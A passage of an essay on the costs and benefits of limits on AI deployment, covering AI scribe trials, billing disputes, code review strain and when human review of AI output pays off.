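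Satisfaction doesn't reliably indicate time saved either. Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, compared physicians' opinions of an AI scribe with the time the record software logged. *Subjective and Objective Impacts of Ambulatory AI Scribes* (2026) reports that 86.5% of 252 physicians thought the scribe reduced their documentation time, but their answers had no clear relation to the measured change. A physician whose time hadn't changed still had a 31% predicted chance of reporting a significant reduction. Those physicians may have noticed that the work took less mental effort.

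The benefit of saved time depends on how it is used. A hospital can schedule more appointments or let doctors go home earlier, but it can't use the same minutes for both. The UCSF researchers warn that asking physicians to see more patients could cancel out the gain in well-being.

### A formula for the value of each case

The average value of an AI system per case is

*V* = *b* − *r* × *c* − *p* × *h* − *F*/*n*

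where

- *b* is the benefit of the AI's help, after the software fee
- *r* is the share of cases that a person reviews before the output takes effect, and *c* is the cost of one review
- *p* is the chance that a harmful error remains, and *h* is the cost of that harm
- *F* is the fixed cost of governance per year, and *n* is the number of cases per year.

Suppose a hospital group and a small clinic both use AI to draft replies to patients. All the numbers below are invented.

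| | Hospital group | Small clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts a year | 2,000,000 | 10,000 |
| Benefit per draft | $6.00 | $6.00 |
| Review of every draft, two minutes at $1.50 | −$3.00 | −$3.00 |
| Remaining harm, 1 in 10,000 at $5,000 | −$0.50 | −$0.50 |
| Governance, $300,000 or $30,000 a year | −$0.15 | −$3.00 |
| Value per draft | $2.35 | −$0.50 |

The group gains $4.7 million a year and the clinic loses $5,000, although they use the same software equally well. The group spends ten times as much on governance but spreads that cost over 200 times as many drafts. The clinic would need 12,000 drafts a year to break even. If ten such clinics shared one $30,000 governance arrangement, each would gain $2.20 per draft.

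Review can cancel the whole benefit. If checking a draft takes four minutes instead of two, the check costs $6.00, and even the hospital group loses money.

Either organisation could review fewer drafts. Suppose reviewers catch four in five harmful errors, so that five in 10,000 unreviewed drafts cause harm. If staff check only one draft in ten, review costs an average of $0.30 per draft and the remaining harm costs $2.30. The group's value rises to $3.25 and the clinic's to $0.40. The clinic now has a net gain, but it lets through more than four times as many harmful errors.

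Reviewing a draft is worthwhile when the harm it prevents costs more than the review. In this example, each review costs $3.00 and reviewing 10,000 drafts prevents four harms, so review is worthwhile if each harm costs more than $7,500. The result depends heavily on the cost of each harm, *h*, which few organisations know well. They are also likely to underestimate it, because the patient bears most of the harm and may never sue, but *h* should include her loss even if she doesn't.

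The fixed cost is also easy to underestimate. *A Novel Playbook for Pragmatic Trial Operations* describes how UW Health, the University of Wisconsin's health system, divided its scribe programme into governance, user experience, technical work, coding compliance and analytics. *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026) explains that the vendor can update the scribe without notice, so the team tests for sudden changes in its use over rolling two-week periods. A three-doctor practice could do much less than this, but it would still have to do some of the work.

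### What the scribe trials found

Two randomised trials published in 2025 give the best estimates of what AI scribes do for clinicians. In the larger one, *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, Paul Lukac of UCLA Health and his colleagues randomly assigned 238 physicians to use Nabla, Microsoft's DAX or their usual way of writing notes for two months. Compared with the control group, time spent on notes fell by 9.5% with Nabla and 1.7% with DAX, though the DAX result could be chance.

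24x7 reports that the average Nabla user's time per note fell 15%, from 4 minutes 30 seconds to 3 minutes 49 seconds. The trial's estimate of Nabla's own effect is only 9.5%, so physicians without a scribe must have become faster too. A 9.5% reduction is about 26 seconds a note, or less than nine minutes over a day of 20 visits. Physicians used Nabla in only 29.5% of visits, however, so the saving may have been larger in those visits.

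Both scribes appeared to improve well-being by similar amounts. Scores for burnout and working conditions improved by nearly three points on a scale from 10 to 50, and physicians rated their workload as lower. DAX did not measurably save time, so the relief it brought probably had another source, such as not having to remember a conversation while typing it. However, physicians knew whether they had a scribe, and those pleased to get one may have answered more favourably. Physicians also reported that clinically significant inaccuracies occurred "occasionally", and the trial recorded one mild adverse event.

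In Wisconsin, 66 practitioners started using a scribe made by the company Abridge at randomly assigned times. Their scores for exhaustion and disengagement fell by 0.44 points on a five-point scale, according to the review *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*. Their professional fulfilment did not clearly improve. Afshar and Baumann found that the practitioners spent about 20 minutes less on notes per eight-hour day. This larger time saving may reflect heavier use, since a typical participant used the scribe for 71% of notes. An apparent reduction in after-hours work was no longer statistically significant when the researchers removed the most extreme values.

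A study without random assignment had a result in the same range. Rotenstein and colleagues compared 1,809 clinicians who adopted scribes with others at five US academic institutions, and found that adoption was associated with 16 fewer minutes of documentation per eight scheduled hours, according to *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice*. *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation* reports a much larger reduction of 69.1%, but this was in simulated visits, so a hospital that budgets on that figure will save less time than it planned for.

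AI scribes may also write worse notes than clinicians do. Researchers at the Veterans Health Administration had 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians write notes from recordings of the same five visits. RT Magazine reports that raters who didn't know who had written each note scored the AI's lower. Rebecca Andrews, a physician, told TechTarget in *AI scribe note quality under question as adoption grows* that the time saved had "been replaced with the time that's required to review". Her description fits some doctors better than others, because the trials counted editing time as well as writing time and still found that Nabla and Abridge saved time.

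None of these results concerns patients' health. UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time* calls for longer studies of the quality, cost and experience of care. For now, the best-supported benefit is that clinicians are less exhausted. Some hospitals also save money directly. UW Health reduced the number of practitioners using remote human scribes from 250 to 35 and cut costs by $4.4 million, but a clinic that never paid for human scribes can't make that saving.

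### Scribes and higher bills

Hospitals can also earn more with an AI scribe. *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity* (Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues, 2026) compared UCSF physicians who adopted a scribe with those who didn't. Adopters' output rose by 5.8% in relative value units, the points Medicare uses to set payment for a doctor's services. UCSF estimates the gain at about $3,044 a year per physician, with no rise in refused claims. Adopters also completed 0.8 more visits a week, according to Becker's *AI scribes boost RVUs, but may increase costs*, but the researchers couldn't tell how much of the rise in output came from extra services and how much from more accurate documentation and coding.

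This difference matters for premise 7 because an extra visit may help a patient, while a higher charge for the same visit only moves money to the hospital from an insurer, and eventually from the people who pay premiums. If the hospital counts that charge as part of *b*, its scribe will look valuable even if nobody is healthier or less tired.

Insurers believe much of the increase is unjustified. HFMA's *Payer study* (2026) reports that Blue Health Intelligence, a data partner of the Blue Cross Blue Shield insurers' association, attributed $2.3 billion of extra spending over three years to hospitals' AI-enabled coding, a category that includes more than scribes. Fortune described a related insurers' report on maternity care, in which a diagnosis commonly treated with blood transfusions appeared more often in bills while transfusions barely increased. At the hospital system with the steepest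 rise, an audit found that fewer than 20% of cases met the clinical criteria for the diagnosis. The same report attributes more of the overall rise in costs to labour and supplies than to AI.

Hospitals, which like the insurers have money at stake, reply that their patients are sicker. The American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026) calls the insurers' claims unsubstantiated. It points to an ageing population, changes in coding rules and the movement of simpler cases out of hospital. It also accuses some insurers of using automated tools to reduce payments without reading the medical record.

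Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing* examined six health systems that adopted AI scribes. Between 2018 and 2024, the share of new-patient visits billed at the two highest levels rose by roughly 12 to 20 percentage points. Trilliant Health thinks fuller documentation is the likely reason. But the analysis had no comparison group, much of the period came before most hospitals used AI scribes, and the billing rules changed in 2021, so it can't show that scribes caused the rise, or whether the higher bills were correct.

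The Wisconsin trial offers some support for the hospitals' view. Professional coders rated how well the diagnoses on bills matched the notes, giving AI-drafted notes 6.87 out of 10 and human-written notes 5.94. These scores don't measure whether the notes exaggerated what happened in the room. Trilliant Health points out that scribes create a record of each visit, which makes an audit possible. If an independent coder compared a random sample of bills with the recordings, a hospital could find out how much of its extra revenue it had earned.

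### More code than finished software

Software companies have better data on output than clinics do, because their tools log almost everything. In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized company set a goal to double the number of code changes each engineer completed. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The company reached the goal in the tenth month. The main estimate is that AI raised a developer's output to 1.46 times its earlier level and that wider trends at the company account for the rest of the increase.

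Human reviewers could not keep up with the changes, which grew 3.1 times in number while the number of reviewers grew 1.5 times. The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a person fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review grew from about 19% to 84%.

These figures suggest that each reviewer did about as much careful reviewing as before. If there were 3.1 times as many changes and 21% of them received comments, the number of commented changes rose by about two thirds, only slightly more than the number of reviewers did. The additional code went mostly to software or to people who approved it without comment. In terms of the formula, the company preserved its gain by reducing *r*.

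It is unclear whether that was a mistake. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, but He and colleagues caution that this measure misses many defects and maintenance problems. Developers also chose when to adopt AI, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The company had many new projects and unlimited budgets for AI tools, so the researchers regard its gains as an upper bound, not an industry average.

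AI tools can increase the amount of code written without an equal increase in useful software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for sharing code. Successive generations of AI tools raised coding activity by a cumulative 40%, 140% and 180%. According to MIT Sloan, this led to 50% more projects and 30% more releases, but downloads did not rise in line with the number of additional apps in app stores.

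Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to human bottlenecks. They estimate an elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort of 0.25, so if AI becomes 10% cheaper relative to human work, developers use only about 2.5% more AI per unit of human effort. People still have to do the parts that AI doesn't. Downloads are an imperfect measure of value, since a program that saves an accounts department a day each month may have only four users, but they at least show that more apps did not attract more use overall.

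McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026) reports a similar gap across whole companies. Eight in ten respondents thought AI had improved their own productivity, but the share who said it had contributed to operating profit was essentially unchanged from a year earlier, even though organisations were using AI in more business functions. According to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*, the survey drew 1,719 responses between May and June, and 12% of respondents reported scaling agents in IT, the function where this was most common. McKinsey sells advice on using AI, so it benefits if executives believe that profits are available but hard to reach without help. Respondents may also be unable to separate AI's effect on profit from other influences.

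None of this proves that limits caused the gap. Benefits may take time, as they did for the developers, whose output roughly doubled only after nine months of using AI. A company that removed human review to speed up work would still have to find customers for what it produced.

### When limits delay help

The most serious objection to limits is that they can delay help for people who would otherwise get none. A patient in a district without enough doctors can't simply choose a good consultation over supervised AI. If her clinic waits a year for evidence before using AI, she may wait a year for treatment. Similarly, a pupil who falls behind while her school considers a tutoring product can't get that year back.

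Scarcity makes review harder too, because the reviewers are the same professionals who are in short supply. How much this matters depends on how long a review takes. A doctor who works 40 hours a week can see 160 patients for 15 minutes each. If an AI assistant prepares each case and she needs two minutes to check it, she can review every case and still treat 1,200 patients a week, more than seven times as many. If a proper check takes ten minutes, she can treat only 240. The case for removing review is therefore strongest where checking takes nearly as long as the work, but those are also the cases where the doctor has the most to check.

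The harm from waiting depends on whether the tool works. Suppose it would prevent serious harm in one patient in 200 and cause it in one in 1,000. Withholding it from 10,000 patients would then lead to 40 more serious harms than using it. If the rates were reversed, withholding it would prevent 40. Before a trial, nobody knows which is true. In Kenya, where doctors are scarce, AI advice improved clinicians' notes but did not clearly improve patients' health. Advocates of faster deployment therefore can't assume that every month of delay leads to deaths. The trials of AI tutors also had mixed results.

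Defenders of limits reply that people with little access to care benefit more from a good tool but are also harmed more by a bad one. If the AI chooses the wrong drug, a regular doctor may notice the mistake, but a patient without one may not find out until they need an emergency department, and there may not be one nearby.

Failures can also reduce the public's trust, which can prevent people from using better tools later. The Illinois ban on AI therapy, for example, applies to good products as well as bad ones. This argument deserves some weight, but its advocates need to use it carefully, because nobody can measure in advance how much trust a failure would destroy, and an official could cite that risk to justify any delay.

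On balance, the argument from delay supports gathering evidence faster, but not going without it. Governments could pay for more reviewers during a trial, and clinics could pool their cases. A limited rollout also helps people while it produces evidence. In the Kenyan trial, half of the clinicians had the tool from the start, so their patients did not have to wait for the results. If a trial shows a clear benefit, the deployer should remove limits it no longer needs as promptly as it would add new ones after a failure, though few agreements require this.

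### Rules for low-risk uses

Staff often complain that organisations apply the same approval process to a newsletter as to a diagnosis. The formula shows when they are right. Suppose a school office wants AI to draft 40 newsletters a year and values the help at $20 per newsletter, or $800 in total. If approval takes 20 hours of staff time at $50 an hour, it costs $1,000, which is more than the first year's benefit. Approval also prevents little harm, because a mistake in a newsletter can usually be fixed with an apology.

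A school can avoid requiring permission for each use by approving a class of uses once. For example, it could let staff use an approved assistant without further permission if the request contains no personal data and the person who reads the output would notice a mistake and could easily undo it.

This complaint does not apply to most organisations, though. Many schools and small businesses have no AI policy at all, so they are more likely to have too few limits on risky uses than too many on trivial ones.

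People who want a tool also tend to underestimate its risks. Many hospitals chose scribes as a first use of AI because writing notes seemed less dangerous than recommending treatment. That is probably correct for an individual patient, but across millions of visits, small changes in notes may have affected bills enough to start a dispute over billions of dollars. *Policy brief*, an article on what it calls a coding arms race, reports that vendors now sell scribes partly on the revenue they bring in. A low-risk use therefore needs quick approval, an entry in the inventory and an occasional review of its total effect.

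### Tasks that keep their value under tight limits

An AI system keeps most of its value when people review all its output, if they can check that output much faster than they could produce it themselves. A doctor can check a draft note about a visit she has just finished, and a teacher can check a quiz on a book she knows. A nurse who asks when a patient last had a tetanus injection can open the linked record in seconds. The AI doesn't need to act without review in these tasks, and removing the check would save little time.

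Some systems are valuable because of their limits. A tutor that withholds the answer until the pupil has tried helps pupils learn more than one that doesn't, even though it finishes fewer exercises. An assistant that can read only the selected patient's record still answers most questions about that patient.

Other tasks are worth giving to an AI only if it can act alone. The benefit in each case is so small that even a brief review would cancel it out. Examples include appointment reminders, absence messages to parents, the sorting of routine invoices, and replies that people need at three in the morning. Mistakes in these tasks are mostly minor and easy to correct, so a deployer can justify autonomy by testing the AI beforehand and checking samples of its work afterwards. The same is true of some code changes, if automatic tests catch most faults and developers can reverse the changes.

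The balance of gains and costs is harder to judge for prescription renewals. Utah patients pay Doctronic $4 for each one. If a doctor's time costs $1.50 a minute, a two-minute review costs $3 and a three-minute review costs $4.50, more than the patient paid. The company therefore has a strong reason to stop having doctors review renewals in advance for every drug on its list. That may be reasonable for an acne cream but not for a blood thinner. If careful review makes blood thinner renewals unprofitable at $4, Doctronic can charge more for them or leave them to doctors.
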